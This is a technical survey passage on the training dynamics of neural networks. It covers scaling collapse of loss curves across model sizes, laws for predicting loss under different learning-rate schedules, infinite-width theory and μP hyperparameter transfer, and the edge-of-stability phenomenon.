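The laws for final loss predict only the loss when training stops. A loss curve plots the loss throughout training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* that small and large models can have the same loss curve, drawn at different scales. The curve from a cheap run of a small model, once rescaled, then shows the whole path that an expensive run of a large model should take.

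### Putting the curves on one scale

Qiu and colleagues trained families of models that differed mainly in width. In the main family, transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters learned to predict the next pixel of small greyscale images. A second family predicted moves in chess games, and a third, made of plain seven-layer networks, learned an artificial mathematical function. The procedure had four steps:

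1. Train each model at a constant learning rate with five random seeds, and estimate from these runs the compute-optimal number of tokens for each size. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights.
2. Train each model for that number of tokens under the schedule of interest, for example one that lowers the learning rate steadily to zero.
3. Fit a power law with a floor E to the final losses, and subtract E from every curve.
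4. Divide each curve by its own final value, and measure time as the fraction x of the run completed.

The normalised curve is therefore

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E).

The division makes every curve end at 1, but nothing in the procedure forces the curves to agree earlier. Yet they lay almost on top of one another for most of training. Physicists call this scaling collapse and also see it in magnets of different sizes, among other systems. The shared curve depended on the learning-rate schedule but not on the size of the model.

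Collapse is a practical form of closure. Once the training plan is fixed, anyone who knows the shared curve, the floor and the loss at one moment can work out the loss at every later moment.

### Smaller differences than between repeat runs

Qiu and colleagues compared two measures of spread. The collapse deviation, Δ(x), is the standard deviation of ℓ(x) across all sizes and seeds, divided by its mean. The noise floor, σ(x), is the relative spread of the loss above E when one model is trained repeatedly with different seeds. At a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of the run. When the learning rate decayed to zero, Δ fell below σ, in some cases for the whole second half of training. They call this supercollapse, meaning that models of different sizes differ less after normalisation than repeat runs of one model do before normalisation.

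This happens because the procedure divides each curve by that run's own final loss. Suppose that a run's loss above E at time x is 1 + ψ(x) times the average for its size. After the division, its relative error is about ψ(x) − ψ(1). A run whose loss is slightly below average at x is usually still below average at the end (x = 1), so most of the deviation cancels, leaving only the noise that enters between x and the end. A low learning rate adds little noise. Theory predicts that Δ² is proportional to η·(1 − s), where η is the current learning rate and s is the share of the run's total learning rate already used up. The measured deviations followed this rule closely across many schedules.

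If Qiu and colleagues had divided by the average final loss for each size, Δ would have been as large as σ. Supercollapse therefore does not let anyone predict the loss of a single run more precisely than seed noise allows. It is useful because it makes small differences in shape visible without many repeat runs.

Collapse also occurs in image generators. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, trained text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters at a constant learning rate. After the first 15 per cent of training, the deviation between sizes was no larger than the variation between random seeds. They could test this only for the three smallest models, up to 250 million parameters, because they did not repeat the larger runs with different seeds.

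### Why balanced power laws give a single curve

At a constant learning rate, every moment of a run is also the end of a shorter run, so Hoffmann's formula for the final loss should describe the whole curve. After a fraction x of its D tokens, a model with N parameters has a loss above the floor of

A/N^α + x^(−β)·B/D^β.

The first term is the size penalty and the second is the data penalty. In a compute-optimal run α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, so the final data penalty is r = α/β times the size penalty. Dividing the loss at x by the loss at the end then gives

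ℓ(x) = (1 + r·x^(−β)) / (1 + r).

N has cancelled, so models of every size follow the same curve. With the refitted constants for Hoffmann's data, a tenth of the way through training the loss above the floor would be 64 per cent higher than its final value, and halfway through it would be 14 per cent higher.

The cancellation requires the ratio of the two penalties to stay constant as models grow. If the amount of data grows too fast, the data penalty shrinks faster than the size penalty, r falls, and the curves of larger models lie lower. Qiu and colleagues deliberately caused this failure in the chess models. They had estimated that the best number of tokens grows as N^1.02. When they used N^1.2 instead, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated.

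However, the ratio does not have to be optimal. If every model trains on ten times its optimal data, r is smaller but still the same at all sizes, so the curves still collapse. Collapse can therefore show that data grows at the right rate with model size, but not that the amount of data is optimal.

### What a falling learning rate changes

Most real runs lower the learning rate, which bends the curve away from a sum of power laws. Qiu and colleagues explain the bend with a model of gradient noise. Each update uses a small random batch of data, so the gradient is slightly wrong and the parameters jitter around the path they would otherwise take. The jitter raises the loss in proportion to the learning rate. For a bowl-shaped loss, and once training is well under way,

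L ≈ F(S) + ¼·η·V,

where S is the sum of all the learning rates so far, F(S) is the loss without noise, and V is the total variance of the gradient noise. Comparing two runs at the same S removes the unknown F:

L_new ≈ L_constant + a·(η_new − η_constant)·V.

The theoretical value of a is ¼. A single value of 0.21 fitted the image transformers well across schedules, model sizes and run lengths, and 0.26 fitted the plain networks. But Qiu and colleagues measured V during the new run, so the formula is more an explanation of the curve than a forecast. They also left out a term for the change in V between the two runs. That term is usually 3 to 10 times smaller than the one they kept. Including it sometimes made the fit worse, so the good agreement may come partly from errors that cancel.

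V divided by the loss above the floor was roughly the same function of x for every model size. Lowering the learning rate therefore multiplies the loss above the floor by a factor that depends on the schedule and x but not on N, so curves that collapse at a constant learning rate should also collapse under any other schedule.

### Language models trained with practical recipes

These experiments used small models and left out weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and changed width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay together as the models grew. The curves collapsed when models of different sizes had the same shape of learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same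 timescale for AdamW, a widely used optimiser.

AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of weight decay, and then adds the new update. Old updates gradually fade, so the weights are a running average over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. As a share of a run of T steps, the timescale is

τ = 1/(ηλT).

A short timescale τ gives fast early progress but averages away less of the noise. In a 610-million-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately. Runs with the same τ had very similar curves, regardless of which setting had changed. The curves of models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, spanning a thousandfold range of compute, roughly coincided when τ was approximately constant and the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models did not coincide, because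 both τ and the number of tokens per parameter varied across the family.

The group had found earlier that the best τ depends only on the number of tokens per parameter. A family with a fixed ratio and the best τ for it should therefore collapse without further effort. To test this, Bergsma and colleagues trained the Celerity models, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, at three ratios:

| Tokens per parameter | Agreement between sizes |
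|---|---|
| 20 | Small early deviations, which the team attributes to different warmup lengths |
| 80 | Tight collapse |
| 234 | Larger models drift away late in training |

In the late drift, the loss on training data fell more than expected, while the loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections.

Qiu and colleagues found that their normalised curves collapsed only if they first subtracted the right floor from the loss, but Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by subtracting nothing. Dividing the total loss without subtracting a floor is a less strict test. In the worked example for Chinchilla, the floor makes up 92 per cent of the final loss, so a 10 per cent difference in the rest changes the total by less than 1 per cent.

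### Finding a fault and stopping early

Because a run in progress has no final loss to divide by, Bergsma and colleagues chose the divisor that best matched the run's curve to a small model's curve between 25 and 50 per cent of training, then watched for departures from the small model's curve.

This helped in their first 1.8-billion-parameter run at 234 tokens per parameter. The raw loss rose visibly only after 90 per cent of training, but comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at about 60 per cent. The job had restarted on a new allocation of computing hardware at that point, so the team looked for a software fault instead of a problem with the data used late in training. They found a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed data in portions of certain sizes. They fixed the code and restarted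 from a point before the error, and the run then followed the reference curve closely.

The fitted divisor is also a forecast of the final loss, so tuning takes less compute. Engineers can train a large model briefly with each candidate setting, match each partial curve to the shared curve for that setting, and keep the candidate with the lowest forecast. In a search for the best weight decay, this method picked a setting with almost no loss penalty after 30 per cent of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and after 10 per cent for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far worked for the larger model but failed for the smaller one, because curves with different τ can cross. The shared curves came from a formula fitted to models with 111 million parameters, which needed about a thousandth of the larger model's compute.

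### Predicting the curve under a new schedule

Collapse lets us use the loss curve of one model size to predict that of another under the same schedule. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, keep the model size fixed and change the schedule. They first observe that two runs with the same sum of learning rates have similar losses. For example, 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00009 add as much to the sum as 900 steps at 0.0003. But the run that has lowered its learning rate has a somewhat lower loss, and in this example the gap grew from zero to about 0.09 before levelling off. A power law described this growth better than an exponential curve.

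Luo and colleagues treat any schedule as a series of small cuts and add up their benefits:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − B·Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·[1 − (1 + C·ηₖ^(−γ)·Sₖ)^(−β)].

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates from the start of training to step t, and Sₖ is the sum from step k to step t. The first two terms give the loss of a run at a constant learning rate. The bracket is close to zero just after the cut at step k and rises towards 1, so each cut lowers the loss gradually. The seven constants come from a fit, and A, B, α and β are not the same as in Hoffmann's formula.

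For each model size, Luo and colleagues fitted their formula to just three runs. One kept the learning rate constant, one lowered it along a smooth curve (a cosine schedule), and one made a single sudden cut to 30 per cent. The test runs included schedules three times as long, cuts of other sizes, and "warmup-stable-decay" schedules, which hold the rate constant and lower it only near the end. They compared their results with those of the momentum law, a rival formula in which the benefit of a cut levels off exponentially, and so sooner than in a power law.

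| Parameters | Mean absolute error in loss, multi-power law | Mean absolute error in loss, momentum law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 0.0047 |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.0068 |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.0071 |

The multi-power law's predictions were off by less than 0.2 per cent of the loss on average. These errors were still several times the standard deviation across random seeds, which was about 0.001.

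Luo and colleagues then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss and trained models with it. Such a search tends to pick schedules whose loss the formula underestimates, and they show that the momentum law leads to a degenerate schedule. The multi-power law led to a schedule whose final loss was more than 0.02 lower than the cosine schedule's. It held the learning rate steady and then lowered it almost to zero, much like warmup-stable-decay, although the law had not been fitted to any schedule of that kind. It also beat carefully tuned versions of warmup-stable-decay.

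The constants have to be fitted again for each model size and batch size, and the accuracy declines somewhat when the peak learning rate is higher. Later laws try to rely less on curve fitting. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives its formula from a model simple enough to solve. The loss is a floor, plus a noise-free term, plus the noise from every earlier step:

L = L∞ + F(S) + Σⱼ K(S − Sⱼ)·ηⱼ².

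Here Sⱼ is the sum of the learning rates up to step j, and K describes how the noise from that step fades. A fit to one run with two sudden cuts in the learning rate predicted the loss curves for cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules well for models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces the learning rate with an effective rate that accounts for the size of the weights. A law fitted to runs with and without ordinary weight decay also applied to runs with a different method of controlling the weights. These results also affect the laws for final loss, because a change in the learning-rate or batch-size schedule can alter a measured exponent even if the model and the data stay the same, as *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out.

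### Combining the shape with the end point

The shared curve gives the loss only relative to its final value, and the final-loss law gives only that final value. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) combine the two to predict the whole curve in absolute terms. They also ignore a short opening phase of training and fit the constant that they subtract. Across four choices of learning rate and weight decay, the typical distance of a normalised curve from the shared one ranged from 0.002 to 0.006, on a scale where every curve ends at 1. When they kept the opening phase, it ranged from 0.026 to 0.034.

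A fit to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters predicted the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent. The average error was 0.16 per cent, compared with 1.06 per cent for Qiu and colleagues' normalisation and 0.71 per cent for a version close to that of Bergsma and colleagues.

Bu and colleagues also applied the method to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. They took Microsoft's published law for the final loss and fitted the shape to much smaller models and to the first 3 of the large run's 95 recorded points. Those 3 points all came before 23 per cent of training. The remaining points lay within 0.68 per cent of the prediction, although the large run used about 130 times the compute of the smaller models. This is an impressive extrapolation, but they made it after the run had finished, and it depended on Microsoft's law for the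 final loss.

### When the curves do not collapse

Collapse fails when engineers scale the settings badly. Qiu and colleagues showed this by training their plain networks with the same learning rate at every width, instead of adjusting it by the rules that keep training consistent as width grows. The curves separated even among the smaller networks, whose final losses were nearly identical under both methods. A team can therefore detect a scaling mistake on small models before it visibly harms large ones.

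Because of the same sensitivity, the curves share one shape only when the schedule, optimiser, timescale and number of tokens per parameter all match, but developers often train their smaller models on far more data per parameter than their larger ones. Bu and colleagues also advise using models with at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100. When they applied their method to public models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the average error was at most 1.3 per cent on each of 11 sets of test text, but the worst errors were between 3.5 and 6.9 per cent.

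Collapse is also weak evidence that the settings are good. Bu and colleagues saw collapse with learning rates and weight decay at a quarter of their best values and at two and a half times those values, as long as both changed with training length by the same rule. Chickering and colleagues infer from the collapse of their image models' loss curves that training was at or near the compute-optimal point, but the curves of a family trained consistently away from that point could also collapse.

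A run can depart from the shared curve even when nothing has gone wrong. The software fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter run and the late drift of the larger Celerity models both appeared as departures, and the team had to investigate each one to find out whether there was a problem.

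## Very wide networks, and settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Small and large models have loss curves of the same shape only if engineers adjust the learning rate correctly as the network grows. Theorists derived the rules for this adjustment by studying the training equations as the width n, the number of neurons in each layer between input and output, goes to infinity.

### Why width makes a network predictable

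A neuron in a wide network adds up n signals, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the sum is typically about √n instead of n. Dividing the sum by √n keeps its typical size steady as n grows. By the central limit theorem, the result follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how the weights were drawn. The width of that curve depends on the average squared signal in the layer below, and an average over n neurons varies less between random starts as n grows. Two wide networks with different random weights therefore have nearly the same averages in every layer.

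Terms that share a sign do not cancel, so n of them add up to about n. Training changes the weights in a way that produces such terms, because gradient descent moves each weight according to the signal that passes through it. Most of the results below come from this difference between √n and n.

### Training with a fixed kernel

The tangent kernel K records how much training on one input changes the output at another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the infinite-width limit K no longer depends on the random start and stays constant throughout training. The two-weight network from the beginning shows why, if we give it n pairs of weights instead of one. Let the output be

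u = (1/√n)·Σ aᵢ·wᵢ,

and let the wanted output again be 2. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = −(u − 2)·K, with K = (1/n)·Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), and dK/dt = −4u(u − 2)/n.

If training starts from u = 0 and K = 2, these equations imply K² = 4 + 4u²/n. When the output reaches 2, K has risen from 2 to 4.47 with one pair of weights, to 2.04 with a hundred pairs and to 2.0004 with ten thousand. Each weight moves about 1/√n as far as it would with a single pair, but the moves all push the output in the same direction.

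When the weights barely move, a first-order expansion around the starting parameters θ₀ describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient at the start is a fixed list of numbers for each input x, so the right-hand side is linear in θ. Training becomes linear regression with those numbers as the features. The kernel K(x, x′) is the product of the gradients at x and x′, and for a squared-error loss the outputs on the training data at time t are

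f_t = y + e^(−ηKt)·(f₀ − y),

where y stands for the wanted outputs and f₀ for the outputs at the start. To read this formula, split the initial error into the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns across the training inputs that K merely rescales. Each pattern shrinks independently as e^(−ηλt), where λ is its eigenvalue, the factor by which K rescales it. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108, so the first pattern vanishes about 42 times as fast as the second. Patterns with small eigenvalues are often noise, which is one reason to stop training early.

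With K fixed, the outputs alone form a closed system. But the description is still large, because K has 1.25 billion distinct entries for 50,000 training images and a single output.

### What the linear theory gets right and what it misses

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that if the learning rate is below a threshold, the outputs of a real network of width n stay within a distance proportional to 1/√n of the linear model's throughout training. They also trained 100 networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of the outputs followed the formulas throughout, including at inputs between the training points. A linearised image network with 1,024 channels per layer closely tracked the real one on all 50,000 images of a standard dataset.

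Here the theory predicts the output at individual inputs, which the laws for average loss cannot do. It works best for wide networks and small datasets, and Lee and colleagues found that its error grew with the amount of data. Its predictions were better when they measured the kernel K on the particular network instead of using the infinite-width value. The measured kernel changed by only about 1/n during training, but differed from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n.

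The theory fails for networks that learn features, meaning that their internal signals adapt to the data. In the linear limit, these signals stay as they were at random initialisation and only the output changes. Roberts and Yaida also note that the final network in this limit does not depend on the learning algorithm, although in practice it does. According to Simon and colleagues, linearised networks often need far more data than real ones to learn the same task. They also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, which briefly trains a finished language model further, comes close to the linear regime, so the theory may be more useful there than for pretraining.

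### Depth divided by width

Roberts and Yaida keep the same starting point but calculate the first correction for finite width n, treating 1/n as small. This requires the first three derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, whereas the infinite-width calculation needs only the first. In the corrected theory, internal signals change during training and the choice of learning algorithm affects the trained network.

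The size of the correction depends on the ratio r = L/n, where L is the number of layers. A network without nonlinear responses shows where this ratio comes from. Let q be the average squared signal in a layer, and draw each weight at random with variance 1/n. Passing through one layer multiplies q by an average of n squared Gaussian numbers, which has mean 1 and variance 2/n. Over L layers these random factors compound, and the variance of q, relative to its squared mean, becomes

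(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ e^(2L/n) − 1.

Doubling both depth and width leaves this almost unchanged. For 32 layers the formula gives:

| Width n | Ratio L/n | Typical variation in q between random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.008 | 13 per cent |
| 256 | 0.125 | 53 per cent |
| 32 | 1 | 244 per cent |

At very small r, the infinite-width result describes the network well, but the network is hardly deep in any useful sense. At small but noticeable r, the first correction should be enough, and Roberts and Yaida place most practical networks here. When r is much larger than 1, networks differ so much from one random start to the next that no simple description works. Residual connections, which add each layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input, allow larger values of r. Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas numerically but chose not to print the comparisons, so readers largely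 have to trust that the formulas are accurate for practical networks.

### Two ways to take the width to infinity

The frozen features are a result of dividing the output by √n, and a different scaling avoids them. In the example with n pairs of weights, divide by n instead and multiply the learning rate by n to compensate. The equations become

du/dt = −(u − 2)·K and dK/dt = −4u(u − 2),

with the same K as before. The width has dropped out, so K rises from 2 to 4.47 whether there is one pair or a million. The initial output shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the weights have to move a substantial distance to produce the wanted one.

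Theorists call the limit where features stay frozen "lazy" and the limit where they change "rich". Wang and colleagues used the rich scaling for the 240-neuron network they reduced to 15 averages, so a fixed K predicted its behaviour poorly. Simon and colleagues credit Greg Yang and Edward Hu with showing in 2021 that these are the only two kinds of limit, apart from scalings under which training diverges or does nothing.

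The same contrast appears at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the neurons' average output by 30, the weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons.

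### The maximal update parameterisation

A parameterisation is a set of rules for how the initial weights and learning rates depend on network size. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives each group of weights a learning rate of the form

learning rate = base rate × width^c,

with exponents c chosen so that features in every layer keep changing at a steady rate as the width grows. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the need for it with a single step of training. Take a network f(x) = (V·U)x, where U holds n input weights and V holds n output weights. Under the standard rules the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/n. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ(U·U), a sum of n squares, which is about θn. If θ is 0.01, this term is about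 2.6 at width 256 and 82 at width 8,192.

μP prevents the explosion by lowering the variance of V to 1/n² and using a learning rate proportional to 1/n for V and to n for U. The terms that training adds to the output are then about θ at every width. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would also prevent the explosion, but the input weights of a wide network would then learn almost nothing.

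The exponents depend on the optimiser because Adam (the basis of AdamW) rescales the gradient so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, and plain gradient descent does not.

| Weights | Initial variance | c for gradient descent | c for Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | independent of width | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | 1/width | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 1/width² | −1 | −1 |

The exponent of −1 for hidden weights under Adam follows from the rule for aligned terms. A hidden neuron has n incoming weights, and their changes line up with the incoming signals, so a step of size η changes the neuron's total input by about nη. A learning rate proportional to 1/n keeps this change from growing with n.

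### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

If the best base learning rate is the same at every width, engineers can find it on a small model and copy it to a large one. In a test on small images, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 under the standard rules, but did not shift under μP.

Yang and colleagues then tested 256 combinations of settings on a language model with 13 million parameters and copied the best to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

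The largest model to which "Tensor Programs V" transferred settings was the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with 32 blocks of width 4,096. The researchers tuned the settings on a model of the same depth but only 256 wide, with 40 million parameters, then used them to train the full model. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The final loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and the model did about as well on the paper's tests as a GPT-3 model twice its size. However, the two runs differed in more than their settings. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, and the new model needed higher numerical precision because it kept diverging.

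These experiments are old, but the method has since spread. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use variants of it, and reports that Meta used an internal technique of this type for Llama 4.

Yang and colleagues point out that it is puzzling that the best settings carry over from small models to large ones. If the small model already computed nearly the same function as the large one, nobody would need the large one. The best settings must therefore converge quickly as width grows while the function and its loss converge slowly, and the infinite-width theory does not explain why. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the best settings depend mainly on a few statistics of the network that stabilise early as width grows.

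### A different reason why transfer works across width

μP assumes that weight updates stay aligned with a layer's inputs while the weights themselves behave as if they were random. Kosson and colleagues tested this in language models. They write the relative change in a layer's output as

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights.

The alignment ratio compares how strongly an update acts on the inputs with how strongly the existing weights do. Under μP's assumptions, it grows as √n, where n is the model's width, so a model m times as wide should have relative weight changes √m times smaller. The measured ratio depended on width in this way at the start of training, but it soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, the relative weight changes should have been the same for all widths.

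Weight decay can make the relative weight changes equal in small and large models. After enough steps with AdamW, these changes settle at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. If a model is 16 times as wide, μP divides its learning rate by 16. With the same λ, its relative changes settle at a quarter of the small model's level. Multiplying λ by 16 makes the levels equal. Kosson and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and found that the learning rate transferred well only when λ was increased in this way. This increase also keeps AdamW's averaging timescale τ constant for a given number of steps, which Bergsma and colleagues found was a condition for loss curves to collapse.

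In this account, μP mostly acts as an extra warmup, because it holds back the wide model's updates only at the start. For most of training, the rule worked for a reason that was not in the original theory. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace μP with a stronger ordinary warmup. They trace the broken assumption to batches that are large relative to the width, which are common in practice but impossible in a limit where only the width goes to infinity.

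### Depth, batch size and training length

Yang and colleagues also reported that settings carry over across depth, batch size and training length. They based this on small experiments and gave no theoretical argument. They listed exceptions, including the initial size of the weights, which did not transfer well across depth. Later work has found that each of these dimensions needs its own rule.

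To carry settings over to deeper networks, engineers multiply each residual block's output by depth^(−α). Theory allows any α between ½ and 1. In the infinite-depth limit, signals change smoothly from layer to layer if α = 1 and wander randomly if α = ½. Nolan Dey and colleagues reported in 2025 that settings transferred less well with α = ½. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found that transfer worked with both values, and their largest model did slightly better with ½. They corrected one of the earlier scaling rules and pointed to a flaw in the code that Dey's team released, but it is still unclear which limit is the better guide. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier result that the right learning rate falls as depth^(−3/2), so a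 network four times as deep needs one eighth of the rate. The paper proposes a common depth rule for transformers and two kinds of image network.

When the batch size changes, the aim is for training to follow the same path for the same amount of data. A batch κ times as large means κ times fewer steps. Under Adam with noisy gradients, each step contains a random move of size η, and the total variance of these moves is the number of steps times η². Keeping that total constant requires multiplying η by √κ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the same factor for weight decay. The best settings carried over between batch sizes with these adjustments but not without them.

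The best learning rate does not carry over to longer training either. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained for κ times as many steps at a fixed batch size, it fell roughly as 1/√κ, an exponent of ½. Johan Bjorck and colleagues had earlier fitted exponents that varied with model size from 0.3 to 0.7, a range that includes ½.

For the hidden weights, the rules combine into

η = η_base · (width ratio)^(−1) · (depth ratio)^(α−1) · √(batch ratio / data ratio),

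where each ratio compares the large model with the small one. With 8 times the width, 4 times the depth, 4 times the batch size, 16 times the data and α = ½, the learning rate is ⅛ × ½ × ½, or one thirty-second, of the small model's. The rules also raise weight decay in proportion to width, in line with the findings of Kosson and colleagues.

To test the combined rules, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for each type of component in a model with 50 million parameters, and adjusted them by depth. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then transferred both sets of settings, without further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 420 times the compute. The separate settings still gave faster training, but the speed-up shrank to 27 per cent. Nobody yet knows whether the transfer was imperfect or whether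 separate settings matter less in large models.

These experiments used one dataset and one shape of learning-rate schedule, and that shape may not transfer. In a search over 4,842 simple schedules, the best one for a short run was never the beginning of the best one for a longer run. The rule for training length is therefore a pattern observed with one schedule. It has a plausible theoretical motivation, but weaker support than the rule for batch size.

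### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, a view Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. A computer simulation of heat spreading through a metal bar works similarly: it divides space and time into small cells and becomes more accurate as the cells shrink. Under the hypothesis, a network's width and depth determine how close the approximation is, as cell size does in the simulation, and the learning rate, batch size and dataset size may do the same. Being finite saves compute, memory and data, but typically makes the network perform worse. Refuting the hypothesis would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that cannot be obtained any other way.

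Yang and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 under μP, using the same settings at every width. Apart from one brief stretch, the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, but there was only one run at each width.

In the rich limit, networks learn features even at infinite width, so feature learning does not require finite width. The work of Roberts and Yaida therefore need not count as a counterexample, even though networks in their theory learn features only because their width is finite.

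A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis leaves open which quantities become infinite and how fast each grows relative to the others. If width grows while the dataset stays fixed, a network can eventually fit every training example, and the scaling laws for model size disappear. In compute-optimal training, data and parameters grow together, and the limit may depend on their ratio. The alignment assumption of μP failed because it did not account for a similar ratio, that of batch size to width. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

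## How the learning rate limits the curvature of the loss

Gradient flow, the obvious coarse description of training, treats it as smooth downhill motion. Two of its predictions fail for real networks at practical learning rates: that the loss never rises, and that the learning rate η changes the speed of training but not its path. We can calculate where the failure begins, and a corrected description works much better.

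### A bowl too steep for the step

Take a loss with a single parameter, ½λx², which is a bowl with its lowest point at x = 0 and curvature λ. The slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x_next = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)·x.

If ηλ lies between 1 and 2, x jumps across the bowl at every step but lands closer to the bottom. If ηλ is more than 2, it lands further up the other side each time. The largest curvature at which x does not diverge is therefore 2/η.

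*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in the steep direction by −0.8, so ten steps reduce a distance of 1 to 0.11. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so ten steps increase the distance to 6.2 and fifty steps to about 9,100. The flat direction still converges, with a factor of 0.89, but the run as a whole diverges.

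Near any point, a bowl approximates a network's loss, although the loss as a whole is not bowl-shaped. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness S, the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. The textbook advice is to keep S below 2/η throughout training, where η is the learning rate.

### Sharpness climbs to the limit and stays there

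Cohen and colleagues measured S during full-batch training, in which every step uses the gradient over the whole training set. They trained eleven small networks, some fully connected and some convolutional, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They also tested three standard image networks on all of CIFAR-10, a transformer on text, and simpler networks on artificial tasks.

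The sharpness nearly always rose during training, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. When it reached 2/η, the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as they would in the bowl, and the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at 2/η or just above it, and the loss kept falling over long stretches while fluctuating over short ones. They named this regime the edge of stability.

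In one run, the sharpness started to rise again as soon as the learning rate was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and it stopped rising only when training was back at the edge. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes the limit for a bowl to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over. In networks trained with momentum, the sharpness levelled off at that value.

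This is a strong result for a coarse description, because the formula has no fitted constants and an engineer knows η before training starts. It gives the level of the plateau but not when training will reach it. One exception is cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, where the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. Wider networks also sharpen less, and in the infinite-width limit with frozen features the curvature hardly changes.

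A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability but requires many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a learning rate small enough to stay stable at that peak would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329.

For many of the networks, though not all, gradient descent closely followed the path of gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η, and then departed from it.

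### Why the swings correct themselves

A bowl cannot explain why training survives, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, included the next term of the expansion, which describes how the curvature itself changes. Let u be the steepest direction and x the distance from a central point θ along it. Then

∇L(θ + x·u) ≈ ∇L(θ) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S(θ).

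The first term on the right is the ordinary slope. The second pushes x back across the valley and causes the swings. It changes sign at every step, so its effects cancel over time. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and its effects add up because x² is never negative. This term points towards higher sharpness, and gradient descent moves against it, so large swings push the network towards flatter regions.

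Two equations describe the resulting cycle. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η,

x_next ≈ −(1 + ηy)·x and y_next ≈ y + η·(α − ½βx²).

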